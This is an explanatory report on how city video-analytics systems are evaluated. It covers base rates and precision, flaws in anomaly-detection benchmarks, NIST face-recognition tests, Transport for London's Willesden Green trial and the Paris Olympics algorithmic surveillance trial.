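# City AI video analytics and what they teach about evaluating AI monitors

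## What city video analytics do and how their accuracy is measured

Video analytics is software that detects objects, people, events or identities in camera footage. Cities buy it because they own far more cameras than their staff can watch. Transit operators use it to find people on the tracks, police to look for wanted people and stolen cars, schools to look for guns, and road agencies to count vehicles and catch traffic offenses. In each case the software is a monitor, a system that watches a stream of data and raises alerts for someone to act on.

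France's rules for the 2024 Olympics illustrate what cities ask video analytics to detect. The CNIL, the French data protection regulator, lists eight events that "augmented" cameras could report at large gatherings: abandoned objects, weapons, movement against the common direction of traffic, entry into a prohibited area, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movement, excessive crowd density, and the start of a fire. An authorized agent checks each alert before anyone acts on it, and the law excludes face recognition.

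### From camera to response

In each frame from a camera above a station platform, a detector, usually a neural network trained on labeled pictures, draws boxes around people, bags or vehicles and gives each box a confidence score. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame, so that the software treats a man at the platform edge as the same person from one second to the next. Newer systems often add a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), for instance, combines such a model with an off-the-shelf detector (RF-DETR) and tracker (StrongSORT).

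The next step depends on the task. To detect a defined event, an engineer writes a rule over the tracks, such as "alert if a person stays inside this zone for more than five seconds." The zone, delay and confidence setting are chosen for each camera and its location, which is called site tuning. Software that looks for "abnormal" behavior instead learns from ordinary footage, or from examples of crimes and accidents, and gives every frame or short clip an anomaly score. Face recognition software turns a face into a string of numbers, compares it with the entries on a watchlist and returns the closest ones with similarity scores. A license-plate reader turns the plate into text and looks it up in a list.

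These jobs go wrong in different ways. A zone rule can raise an alert about a cleaner who is allowed to be there. A plate reader can read a plate correctly and still lead police to stop the wrong driver, because nobody removed a recovered car from the list. Anomaly scores have a deeper problem, which *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) describes as rarity not being the same as threat. The standard test sets label a bicycle on a walkway as an anomaly, though it is seldom dangerous.

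Most of these systems produce a score and raise an alert when it exceeds a set threshold. The score is usually not a probability. *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection* (2026) notes that detectors of this type give uncalibrated scores, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of theft, and the choice of threshold matters a great deal. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more real events.

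Raw scores also fluctuate, so a ten-second fight might cross the threshold, drop below it and cross again a dozen times. In *From Frames to Events*, Rashvand, Yao and colleagues (2026) smooth the scores over time, take a majority vote within each short window, and discard anything too brief to be a human action. This leaves one alert with a start and an end. An operator then looks at the clip, accepts or rejects the alert, and decides whether to send anyone.

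Losses along this chain compound. If the software catches 90% of falls and the operator recognizes 90% of those alerts as real, help goes to at most 81% of the people who fell. Field performance, meaning how a system performs at a particular site, therefore depends on that site's cameras, events and staff as well as the software.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Recall is the share of real events that trigger an alert. The false-positive rate is the share of cases without the event that trigger an alert. Both describe the monitor at a given threshold on a given kind of footage. Precision, unlike these two rates, describes the queue of alerts the operator sees. It is the share of those alerts that correctly report the defined event, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of cases in which the event is present.

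The formula takes one step to derive. Out of N clips, Np contain the event, where p is the base rate, and the monitor flags a fraction r of them, where r is the recall. The other N(1 − p) clips contain no event, and the monitor flags a fraction f of those, where f is the false-positive rate. Divide the true alerts by all alerts, and N cancels:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a city's cameras produce 1,000,000 clips a day and 10 of them show a real event. Even with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, the monitor raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, for a precision of 0.9%. If each clip lasts ten seconds, a million clips is the daily output of about 116 cameras. That is an average of eight or nine false alerts per camera each day, and the control room gets one about every minute and a half.

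The same monitor looks quite different when events are common:

| Share of clips with a real event | True alerts per million clips | False alerts per million clips | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 6% | 54,000 | 940 | 98.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.001% (10 in a million) | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Test sets belong near the top of this table. In the four that Rashidi examined, between 6% and 82% of the test frames were anomalous. City cameras looking for weapons or assaults belong near the bottom, where raising recall to 100% would increase precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 111,000.

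A false-positive rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the monitor makes a decision. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of detectors for industrial plants, calculates the number of false alarms for a detector that decides every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% produces about 29. A video monitor that scores ten frames a second makes 864,000 decisions a day on each camera. At 0.1%, it would wrongly flag 864 frames, though merging neighboring frames would reduce the number of alerts.

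The phrase "false alarm rate" can mislead buyers because researchers use it for two different quantities. *Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) defines it as the percentage of normal frames that the system flags. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) defines it as the fraction of alarms that are false. The monitor in the example has a false alarm rate of 0.1% by the first definition and 99.1% by the second.

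Even precision can overstate how useful a system is. An alert that correctly reports a person in a restricted zone doesn't help staff if the person is a contractor working there. The share of all alerts that gave staff a reason to act, called the useful-alert share, can be far below precision, and no public benchmark measures it.

### Benchmarks for abnormal behavior

A benchmark is a fixed, labeled test set with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The usual benchmark for abnormal behavior is UCF-Crime, which Sultani, Chen and Shah released in 2018. It contains 1,900 surveillance videos with 13 types of anomaly, totaling 128 hours according to *Enhancing Weakly Supervised Multimodal Video Anomaly Detection through Text Guidance* (2026). Each training video has only one label, normal or anomalous, because labeling every frame is slow, but the 290 test videos are labeled frame by frame.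 Another benchmark, ShanghaiTech, has milder anomalies, typically someone cycling or skateboarding where people walk. It was filmed on a campus and contains 437 videos from 13 scenes, according to *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026).

The standard metric is the frame-level area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. AUC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold or on how common anomalies are, which makes it convenient for comparing research models but a poor guide to how many alerts a control room will get.

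Scores have risen steadily, with *MemoVAD* (2026) listing 77.9% on UCF-Crime for the 2018 method, 84.3% for one from 2021 and 88.0% for one from 2024. The 2025 and 2026 figures below come from *VIDE* (Nguetche, Belal and colleagues, 2026), except the ShanghaiTech score, which Song and Lee obtained by retraining an earlier method for *Look Inside Each Video* (2026).

| Test set | Content | High recent AUC |
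|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | 1,900 surveillance videos | 91.6% (GS-MoE, 2025) |
| ShanghaiTech | 437 campus videos | 97.7% (CLIP-TSA, retrained 2026) |
| XD-Violence | 4,754 videos, many from films and online sources | 95.9% (VIDE, 2026) |
| MSAD | 240 test videos | 95.3% (VIDE, 2026) |

These numbers may make the problem look closer to solved than it is. Nguetche and colleagues report that VIDE, which needs no training on surveillance footage, reaches 90.3% AUC on UCF-Crime but only 43.3% average precision. Average precision is roughly the mean precision as the threshold falls and recall rises, so it counts false flags against true ones. Anomalies are also far more common in this test set than on a street, which raises average precision.

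AUC pools the frames of all test videos, so nearly all of its comparisons are between frames from different videos. Song and Lee found that only 0.39% of the pairs on UCF-Crime come from the same video. They trained simple classifiers that give each video a single score and repeat it on every frame. These classifiers cannot identify when in a video something happened, yet the best ones reached an AUC of 81.4% on UCF-Crime and 97.2% on ShanghaiTech, the latter half a point below the real detector in the table. An operator needs to know when a camera's view differs from what is normal for that camera.

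Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026), in *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, measured that skill by computing AUC separately for each UCF-Crime video. GS-MoE's score stayed fairly high, at 86.8%, but DSANet, a 2026 model, fell from 89.4% on the pooled score to 69.8%. They also resampled the test videos to check which leads were larger than chance. Among models built on the same image features, no lead of 0.4 to 0.5 points passed this test, yet new methods claim the state of the art on margins of that size. A vendor's claim to beat a rival by half a point on UCF-Crime is therefore almost no evidence that its model is better.

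Rashvand and colleagues scored whole events instead of frames, counting a detection as correct if it overlapped the real event by at least 20% (the shared time divided by the total time the two cover). On the NWPU Campus test set, three models that track body poses had an event precision of just under 10%, or about 11% after smoothing. The models were also weak on that set when scored by frame, with AUCs of 62% to 64%. One of them did better on ShanghaiTech, with a frame-level AUC of 87% and an event precision of 65% before smoothing. Event scoring is closer to what an operator experiences, but it doesn't measure alerts per camera per day, because the clips in a test set are not a day of ordinary footage.

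### NIST's face recognition tests

Face recognition has better tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs companies' software on images the companies never see and reports two error rates together. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for a listed person that fail to return that person above the threshold, which is one minus recall. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for unlisted people that return anyone above the threshold. NIST explains in a fingerprint report card that a single number such as a hit rate is inadequate, because the two errors trade off against each other and both cost money.

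Error rates on still images are very low. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for the Japanese company NEC at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The top vendor changes over time, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced a top result in August 2026. But if 100,000 people walk past a camera in a day, 10 of them are on the list, and NEC's laboratory rates carry over, the formula gives the police about 10 true matches and 100 false ones. Mugshots, which make up much of the still-image test, are also far easier to match than faces in a crowd.

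For crowds NIST has a separate test on video. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compared the best software of 2015 with the best of 2024 on the same footage:

| Scene | People on the list | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
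| Television footage | 935 | 62% | 20% |

That is real progress, and the people filmed were not posing for the camera. The results table also lists the number of false positives allowed at each miss rate. For the concourse, this was ten in 2,883 minutes of video, or about one every five hours. That is closer to a figure a control room could use than anything in the anomaly benchmarks. The rate would be higher in a busier concourse, because false matches increase with the number of faces.

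The scoring is also generous: if the software loses a person and finds her again, one correct match anywhere in the clip counts as a success. That suits an investigator going through recordings, but an officer at a station entrance might get the match after she has left. NIST's *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* page says that uses differ in their tolerance of false positives, whether a person reviews the output, how likely it is that a listed person is present, and the consequences of errors, none of which the test measures for the buyer.

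### Why an open world is harder to test

In open-world monitoring, nobody can list in advance the scenes, objects and behavior that will appear. A toll gate that sorts vehicles into cars, trucks and buses is close to the opposite. A tester can collect a few thousand of each type, in realistic proportions, and the test result will probably still hold next month.

A street camera monitor that looks for only one kind of object can still mistake many other things for it, and no one can list them all in advance. A gun detector's recall can be measured with pictures of guns, but measuring its false-positive rate requires pictures of everything else that people carry, including objects that nobody on the test team thought of.

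Abnormal behavior has no fixed list of events either, and what counts as abnormal depends on the place. In *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?*, Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2026) give the example of a boxing match, where a fight is normal in the ring but not in the audience. They took methods with good UCF-Crime scores and tested them on Street Scene, a test set from a single street where the anomalies include jaywalking and illegal parking. VADTree dropped from 85% to 49%, EventVAD from 82% to 53%, and LAVAD from 80% to 56%. Two methods that had learned from normal footage of that street did better, but reached only 67%.

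Rashidi got a similar result by building a simple detector from one scene's normal footage and testing it on other scenes. Average AUC was 70% on scenes from the same data set and 50%, no better than chance, on scenes from a different one. Stronger detectors might lose less accuracy, but it seems a monitor still has to learn what is "normal" at each site.

One response is to let the user describe in words what counts as an anomaly, but the descriptions still have to cover the anomalies that occur. *Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring* (2026) reports that a system with four fixed text descriptions scored 89% on Avenue, a small campus dataset. The same system scored 70% on ShanghaiTech, because cycling, skateboarding and stray vehicles matched none of the four descriptions.

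Researchers call the user-defined version "open-world" detection, a narrower sense of the term, and it has been hard to test. In *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, Song and Lee (2026) tested a part of a system called LaGoVAD that never receives the user's definition. It scored 84.7% on XD-Violence, against 85.9% for the full system. The scores were close because 88% of the frames the system was supposed to ignore were normal, so a system could score well by detecting any anomaly. When Song and Lee made the full system separate the requested anomaly from other anomalies, it scored 55% on XD-Violence and 50% on UCF-Crime. A city that asked such a system for explosions would also get shootings and car crashes. *ESOM* (2026) introduces a test set aimed at this weakness, in which a pet in a meeting room is an anomaly under one definition and normal under another.

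UCF-Crime's test set is also small, with only 150 normal videos. Abdulaziz and Bondarev point out that frames from one video are so alike that the effective sample size is closer to the number of videos than the number of frames. A sample this small cannot show whether a monitor raises a false alert once in 1,000 clips or once in 111,000, which in the worked example changes precision from 1% to 50%. Only long stretches of ordinary footage from the site can show this. Staff can count the false alerts from that footage, but because it is unlabeled, they cannot count the events the monitor missed. Recall therefore has to be measured in a separate test.

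## Behavior alerts at a London Underground station, 2022-2023

From October 2022 to the end of September 2023, Transport for London (TfL) ran video analytics at Willesden Green, a Jubilee line station in northwest London. The software analyzed footage from the station's cameras and sent alerts to the supervisors on duty. TfL's end-of-trial review, *Smart Stations*, describes the alerts and their failures in detail but contains no precision or recall figures for any of the alerts.

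The project began with a group at TfL that wanted to reduce passenger injuries. In 2021 Virgin Media O2, a telecoms company, showed the group a system it had delivered for Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure. Network Rail's engineers had run into problems at a large central London station, and new smart cameras had added a huge cost. TfL therefore picked a smaller station with many passengers and few staff, and kept the existing cameras, which were analog and had been in the same positions for about 20 years.

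### From 77 ideas to 11 groups of alerts

TfL's team started with 77 possible uses, rated 33 of them as high or medium priority, and settled on 11 groups of uses after talking to station staff and specialists. The groups were crowd counts, unauthorized access, safeguarding, mobility assistance, crime and antisocial behavior, people on the track, injured or unwell people, unattended items, stranded customers, fare evasion, and hazards such as litter.

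Many triggers combined a zone with a time limit. The software sent an alert when someone sat on a bench for more than 10 minutes, stood over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds, or loitered in the ticket hall for more than 15 minutes. TfL chose some of these limits to match behavior from earlier suicide attempts on its network. Other triggers required the software to recognize an object or a posture, such as a wheelchair, a gun or a person lying on the floor.

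Each alert appeared on a desktop computer or an iPad, with images in which the software had blurred every face. The supervisor could mark it as valid and needing action, valid but needing no action, or invalid. If supervisors had answered every alert, their answers would have been enough to calculate both precision and the useful-alert share. TfL doesn't report how many of the valid alerts were marked as needing action.

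Before launching each trigger, the team acted out the event at the station, sometimes for days. A colleague fell on the stairs, and a police firearms officer carried a handgun and a machete around the station outside operating hours. The team used such simulations to train and test the detection models. The test results probably overstate how well the models work on passengers, who don't fall or carry things the way a project team does. The staged events also stayed in the alert counts. TfL warns that they make some of the numbers look high, but doesn't say how many events were staged.

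### What the alert counts include

The software raised over 44,000 alerts during the year. It acknowledged 25,000 of them automatically and sent over 19,000 to supervisors, an average of about 55 a day. TfL gives these counts for individual triggers and groups, all of which may include staged events:

| Alert | Count |
|---|---|
| Fare evasion | over 26,000 |
| Unauthorized access | just over 7,000 |
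| Person over the yellow line | 2,194 |
| Person on a bench for a long time | 1,953 |
| Unfolded bike or e-scooter | 644 |
| Loitering in a safeguarding area | 433 |
| Stranded customer | 127 |
| Unattended item | 76 |
| Arms raised | 66 |
| Wheelchair | 59 |
| Person leaning over the platform edge | 39 |
| Weapon | 6 |
| Smoking or vaping | 4 |

Fare-evasion alerts did not go to station staff, because TfL and the trade unions worried that confronting passengers could lead to violence. TfL had planned for its revenue control team to review them instead, but there were more than 300 on some days, so TfL set the system to acknowledge them automatically. The largest category of alerts therefore got little human checking. The totals are also slightly inconsistent, since fare evasion alone produced more alerts than the 25,000 the system acknowledged automatically.

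TfL's accompanying slides report that supervisors acknowledged over 60% of the alerts and that only 1% were recorded as invalid. The 1% is hard to accept as an error rate, because supervisors did not respond to nearly 40% of the alerts sent to them, and correctly detected simulations counted as valid. Staff also probably left many false alerts unmarked. TfL says the bike and scooter trigger produced high numbers of false alerts, and if only a third of its 644 alerts were wrong, they would already exceed 1% of all alerts sent to supervisors.

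TfL came closest to measuring recall in its work on fare evasion. The team watched several hours of recordings, noted the incidents the software had missed, and used them to improve the models. Fare-evasion alerts then increased enormously, which suggests the earlier version had missed a lot. A tally of hits and misses from those recordings would have given a rough recall figure, but TfL didn't publish one. Without a recall figure, low alert counts are hard to interpret. Four smoking and vaping alerts in a year could mean that almost nobody smoked at the station, or that a 20-year-old camera can't show a cigarette clearly enough.

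### How the alerts failed

Some alerts were recognition errors. The software could not tell an unfolded bike from a permitted one, or an e-scooter from a child's scooter. TfL switched off the bike and scooter detectors after several months of testing and complaints.

The software correctly detected tailgating, where two people pass through a ticket gate together, but many of the pairs were an adult and a child, and the alerts spiked during school travel hours. TfL marked the alerts for adults with children as invalid and set the software to ignore tailgating by anyone shorter than the gate.

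Some alerts were correct but no use to staff, a problem Paris also had later. When a train ended its journey at Willesden Green, the driver and station staff had to check that it was empty, and the software reported the driver in a closed area every time. TfL had not realized how often this happened, and it stopped monitoring one of the platform gates, so a trespasser there would no longer have raised an alert. Litter detection was very accurate, but it found newspapers and paper cups all over a station that already had a regular cleaning schedule. It annoyed the staff so much that TfL disabled it.

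TfL lacked the training data to build an aggression detector, so it used "arms raised" as a substitute. Raised arms are much easier to recognize, but people can threaten someone with their arms down or raise them to wave to a friend. TfL also found that an employee who felt threatened and couldn't reach a radio could raise both arms to alert the supervisor. The 66 alerts came in a period with no reported violence against staff at the station.

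The cameras limited how well all of the models could work. Direct sunlight disrupted detection, and strong shadows across the benches affected some triggers. Because the images were poor, TfL had to restrict most triggers to marked zones, and the software was unlikely to detect anything outside them.

Equipment failures were harder to notice, because a lack of alerts could also mean that the station was quiet. One of the two graphics processors failed, and the team found out when planned test events didn't appear on the dashboard. The system went offline for several days because the SIM card in its router had reached its data limit. A power outage reset a network switch, which revealed that nobody had installed the backup power supply as designed. In September 2022, shortly before the launch, the system crashed daily for several weeks. The device that digitized the camera feeds was sending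 images in bursts, about 4 million in ten minutes instead of the expected 330,000. After these problems, TfL added reports that show whether each camera is online and how many frames the system is processing.

### Six weapon alerts and no known weapons

TfL was pleased with its weapon detector, which raised six alerts. All six presumably came from the tests with the police officer, because TfL reports no weapon alerts or incidents in normal service.

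The six alerts can't be used to estimate recall in real use, because there were no known real events at Willesden Green. A detector switched off after the tests would have had the same record. The true number of weapons is also unknown, since nobody searched the passengers and the cameras couldn't have seen a knife in a bag.

The tests could have given a recall figure for staged events, but TfL doesn't say how many times the officer walked past a camera without setting off an alert. Even six detections in six attempts would be weak evidence, because a detector that catches only 61% of weapons would still catch six in a row about 5% of the time. The officer also carried the weapons in plain view while the station was closed, and detecting them on a crowded platform at rush hour would be much harder.

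The low count is better evidence about false alerts. There were at most six in a year, so they rarely interrupted staff. But a detector with a very high threshold would also produce few false alerts, and it would miss most weapons.

### A screen that staff could ignore

TfL had agreed with the trade unions that using the alert screen would be voluntary. 25 supervisors and managers used it. Some enthusiasts had it open on every shift, while others worked at the station so rarely that they forgot their passwords. A small group didn't want to use it. The office had only one desktop screen, which staff needed for other applications, so TfL mounted an iPad next to it for the alerts. Night staff asked TfL to turn off every alert except "person on track" while the station was closed, because they already knew who was there.

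Supervisors acknowledged fewer alerts toward the end of the trial. Some answered hours or even days late, which raised the average response time. TfL then set the system to acknowledge any alert automatically after one hour, which lowered the average without getting help to passengers any sooner.

Supervisors acknowledged only 36% of about 4,600 safeguarding alerts, the most worrying number in the review. These alerts included the triggers based on past suicide attempts. The real response may have been better, since a supervisor could see an alert and make an announcement without touching the screen.

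Staff found some of the alerts valuable. TfL calls the unauthorized-access alerts extremely useful, even though train drivers also triggered them, and reports that supervisors sent colleagues to people who had gone into closed areas or onto the track. The software also detected several passengers who had fallen and needed help. Wheelchair alerts were useful because Willesden Green has no lift, and some passengers discovered this only after they arrived. A supervisor who saw the alert could send someone to help.

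More than 300 alerts led a supervisor to make an extra announcement asking people to stand behind the yellow line, equal to about one in seven of the 2,194 yellow-line alerts. This is the trial's closest measure of the share of alerts that were useful, but it is rough because some alerts were staged and staff may not have recorded every announcement. TfL does not compare injuries before and during the trial, although the original aim was to reduce them.

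### From safety alerts to repeat fare evaders

TfL had tried using cameras to watch ticket barriers before Willesden Green, but did not extend that trial, according to PoliticsHome's *Test tube*. The plan for Willesden Green included fare evasion from the start, but only to collect statistics. The software was to count people who jumped over, crawled under or pushed through the gates, and blur their faces like everyone else's.

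Toward the end of the first six months, TfL extended the trial for another six to see whether the software could help catch persistent fare evaders. For this, fare-evasion images now had to show faces, and each incident needed a reference number. Inspectors also needed to link incidents involving the same person and to keep those images longer than the original 14 days.

TfL updated its privacy assessment form to cover the new purpose. The form's glossary includes a warning about function creep, the gradual spread of a technology beyond its original purpose. This took only months at the station, compared with years for San Diego's streetlight cameras. TfL's privacy team signed the form in August 2023, less than two months before the trial ended. In its comments, the team still cited the blurring of images as a reason the risk to individuals was low, although the same form exempts fare evaders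 from blurring.

The software did not match faces, so staff had to work out which alerts showed the same person. A station assistant had to see someone evade a fare and report it in the app that TfL uses for workplace aggression and antisocial behavior. A revenue inspector then looked for an alert that fit the report and sent the images to the assistant, who confirmed that they showed the right person. The inspector then searched other alerts for the same face. If the person usually came through between 7:00 and 7:30 on weekdays, inspectors could wait at the gates at that time. Any prosecution would rest on witness statements from staff, because the alerts were used only to help inspectors find the footage.

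This process produced no cases. Station assistants supported the plan and were frustrated by fare evasion, but they filed only a handful of reports. TfL redacted the main reason the assistants gave, but adds that the gates sometimes stood open because of staff availability. Setting up the new process had also taken much of the six months. Better detection would not have solved either problem. The software was already finding far more incidents than anyone could review, and each case still had to start with an employee seeing the offense, at a station TfL had chosen partly for its low staffing.

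### What TfL has done since

TfL's later safety trials have been narrower. At Custom House, on the Docklands Light Railway, software checks camera footage for objects on the rails while ignoring passing trains. BBC News' *TfL aims to use more AI to improve platform safety* reported in January 2025 that TfL was looking for other places to run similar trials.

One such plan was for the Piccadilly line. TfL's *Platform Train Interface (PTI) Safety Detection System* (2025), a procurement notice, announced a £360,000 contract with Bosch for a system that combines ultrasonic sensors with video analytics to detect falls and obstructions at the platform edge. The trial would begin with a shadow run, in which the monitor operates but nobody acts on its alerts. TfL could end the contract after this phase, and would use the system live only if the phase succeeded. By July 2026 the plan was smaller.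 TfL's *Platform Train Interface Trial* (2026) describes laboratory tests followed by a shadow trial at one station, and mentions no live phase. A shadow run lets TfL count false alerts before staff have to deal with them, which it could not do at Willesden Green once alerts were going to supervisors.

TfL now relies heavily on ticket data to find repeat fare evaders. Its Irregular Travel Analysis Platform combines ticketing and journey records with passenger information and camera footage, according to FulhamSW6's *TfL Announces New Measures to Tackle Fare Evasion*. Journey records can reveal a suspicious pattern without a station assistant having to witness each offense. TfL put the evasion rate at 3.4% for April to December 2024, costing £130 million a year, and wants to bring it below 1.5% by 2030. *Inside TfL's crackdown on North Greenwich station's 'barrier bumpers'* (Jaffer, 2026)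 describes an intelligence-led operation that TfL showed reporters at the station in November 2026, where staff caught about 50 people in a day.

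## Algorithmic video surveillance at the Paris Olympics and after

France tried similar software on a much larger scale, with a law written for the purpose and a committee, the Comité d'évaluation, to evaluate the results. Between April and December 2024, the Paris police, two transport operators and the city of Cannes used the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. The main source on the trial is the committee's report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). Unlike TfL's review, it gives the number of correct and false alerts and, for some events, how many alerts mattered to staff.

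Usually, few alerts were relevant to operations. During the Olympics, the RATP, which runs the Paris metro, received 2,085 alerts. Of these, 1,569 correctly reported the event the software was looking for, and 14 were relevant to operations.

### A law for eight kinds of event

French cities including Nice and Marseille had bought video analytics before any law dealt with it. The CNIL and the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills and is the highest administrative court, thought real-time analysis of public spaces needed a law. Security problems at the Champions League football final in May 2022 led a government envoy and a Senate inquiry to recommend such a law.

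Article 10 of the Olympics law of May 19, 2023 allowed a trial of algorithmic video surveillance until March 31, 2025, only to protect sports, recreational and cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. A decree of August 28, 2023 defined the eight situations the software could look for, including abandoned objects and fires. Users could run the software in and around venues and on the public transport serving them. The law banned all biometric identification, and no one could make a decision about a person based on an alert alone. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorize each use, for a month at most.

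The government then narrowed the trial further. It left out drone footage because it considered the technology immature, and it excluded software that keeps learning from the footage it analyzes.

Time was short, so the interior ministry chose the suppliers centrally. The national metrology laboratory tested five products on footage the ministry had made for the purpose. Price counted for 40% of the final mark and technical value for 60%. Technical value included ease of use and the written bid as well as measured detection performance, which counted for only about 22% of the final mark.

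The ministry also divided the country into regions to give different companies a chance. Wintics ranked first for the Paris region and for public transport, Videtics for the southeast and the overseas territories, and Chapvision for the rest of France. Cannes was the only local authority that took part. Wintics therefore supplied the police and both transport operators, Videtics supplied Cannes, and nobody used Chapvision's software. As a result, the findings below are mostly about Wintics's software.

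### Four users and a committee

The SNCF, the national railway, had the clearest need for the software, with about 70,000 cameras in stations and trains and a few dozen people to watch them. The SNCF and the RATP each ran it on up to 300 cameras at a time, and the RATP rotated through 830 cameras during the Olympics to follow the program of events. Both used it to look for intrusions and abandoned objects and to monitor crowd density and movement.

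The Paris police mostly used temporary cameras, often fewer than ten at a site, though one test used about 190. Cannes used 17 cameras, first at its film festival in May 2024 and later at a music awards show, a marathon and a Christmas market. The city has 997 cameras, but most can turn, and a detection zone drawn on the picture becomes useless when the camera moves.

Christian Vigouroux chaired the evaluation committee. Its independent members included four members of Parliament and several academics in law and computing, and the users also had seats. Committee members visited control rooms before, during and after the Games. The committee's statistics came from the users, who each supplied their own counts and chose their own indicators, so comparisons between users are rough.

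### Two kinds of false positive

The Comité d'évaluation distinguishes two kinds of false alert. A technical false positive is an error by the software, such as reporting a shadow as a person on the tracks. An operational false positive matches the settings but is of no interest to staff, such as an alert about a maintenance worker who is allowed on the tracks. In the users' statistics, the alert about the maintenance worker counts as correct.

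Some cases are hard to classify. If a suitcase stands alone on camera for a minute while its owner sits just out of frame, it isn't abandoned, but an operator might still want to check it. The SNCF judged relevance by type of object. It counted objects with no contents or with visible contents, such as buckets and brooms, as irrelevant, and opaque bags and gas cylinders as potentially relevant. The RATP counted an alert as relevant if operators passed it on to the security control room, and the Paris police counted one as relevant if it led the command room to act.

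| User and period | Event | Alerts | Technically correct | Relevant to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 1,222 (79%) | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 193 | 42 (22%) | 2 |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 346 | 305 (88%) | 1 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 270 | 102 (38%) | 21 |
| Police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 359 (90%) | see total |
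| Police, Paralympics | Movement in the wrong direction | 21 | 21 (100%) | see total |
| Police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 4 (57%) | see total |
| Police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 2 (100%) | see total |
| Police, Paralympics | Total | 431 | 386 (90%) | 55 |

At the RATP, a quarter of the alerts were technical false positives, and almost all the rest were correct but irrelevant. Only 0.7% were relevant, and eliminating the technical errors would have increased that share to just 0.9%. It would have helped more with the SNCF's abandoned-object alerts, increasing the relevant share from 8% to 21%.

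The two kinds of error also need different remedies. A supplier can reduce technical errors with better training data. To stop correct alerts about maintenance workers, someone at the site has to change a zone, limit the hours of analysis or set a longer delay between alerts. The RATP's delay was 30 seconds for each camera, event and zone, so one group of workers could trigger a series of alerts. A longer delay would have reduced the repeats but might have hidden a new intrusion.

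Operators had little power to make such changes. They couldn't pause the analysis on a camera themselves, and someone from the interior ministry had to be present whenever the settings changed. The SNCF's video operators asked for permission to pause the analysis and change the settings themselves.

The last column also depends on who else was at the site. The RATP attributed the gap between 1,569 correct alerts and 14 relevant ones to the large number of staff already in its stations, who could notice and handle problems without an alert. The same software might therefore produce a higher share of useful alerts on an ordinary day, even with the same precision.

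### Figures that do not quite fit

Over 56 days at six events, the SNCF counted 660 correct intrusion alerts and 233 false ones, so about 26% were false. For the Olympics alone, it reported 989 alerts (714 intrusions, 270 abandoned objects and 5 cases of crowd density) and said that more than 80% were correct.

If more than 80% of the 989 alerts were correct, at least 792 were. Abandoned objects account for 102 of these and crowd density for 5, which would leave at least 685 correct intrusion alerts. That is more than the 660 at all six events combined, so the totals are inconsistent if the Olympics were one of the six, as the report implies. On the same assumption, the other figures put the correct share for the Olympics between 59% and 78%.

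The police figures include no intrusion alerts, although the software was used to detect intruders during the Paralympics at Vaires-sur-Marne, a rowing and canoeing site east of Paris. The committee saw many false alerts there, caused by branches moving in the wind, animals and insects. Including them might have lowered the 90% precision considerably. The command room acted on 55 alerts, but the committee attributes only one police intervention in the whole trial to the software, so most of these actions presumably did not involve sending officers to an incident.

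A similar gap appears at the RATP. Over the whole trial, 62 alerts reached its security control room, and the committee writes that a few of them led staff to intervene. In its own statement, printed in the same report, the RATP counts all 62 as interventions.

### Bags, fires, falls and weapons

Transport operators badly wanted abandoned-object detection. The SNCF sets up a security cordon for about 14,000 objects a year, and the number of abandoned objects on the RATP's network rose 263% between 2019 and 2023. If staff notice a bag soon after its owner leaves, they have a better chance of finding the owner and keeping the trains running.

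The software was poor at detecting abandoned objects. Of the SNCF's 168 technical false positives, 94 were station furniture and 35 were reflections, puddles or patches of light. Another 81 alerts, for cleaning and maintenance equipment, were counted as correct. The software also sometimes classified people sitting or standing still, including homeless people, as objects. None of the 21 relevant alerts led to an intervention during the Olympics. The SNCF's only intervention over an object came during the Paralympics at the Gare du Nord, where staff set up a cordon and called a dog team.

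Abandoned bags could also go undetected. The software couldn't recognize a bag's owner, so when someone else stood next to an abandoned bag, it could treat the bag as attended. It worked best when the area around the bag was empty, which is rare in a busy station. The legal ban on identifying people probably makes this harder to fix, although the committee discusses matching owners to bags by clothing color and general shape as a possible compromise.

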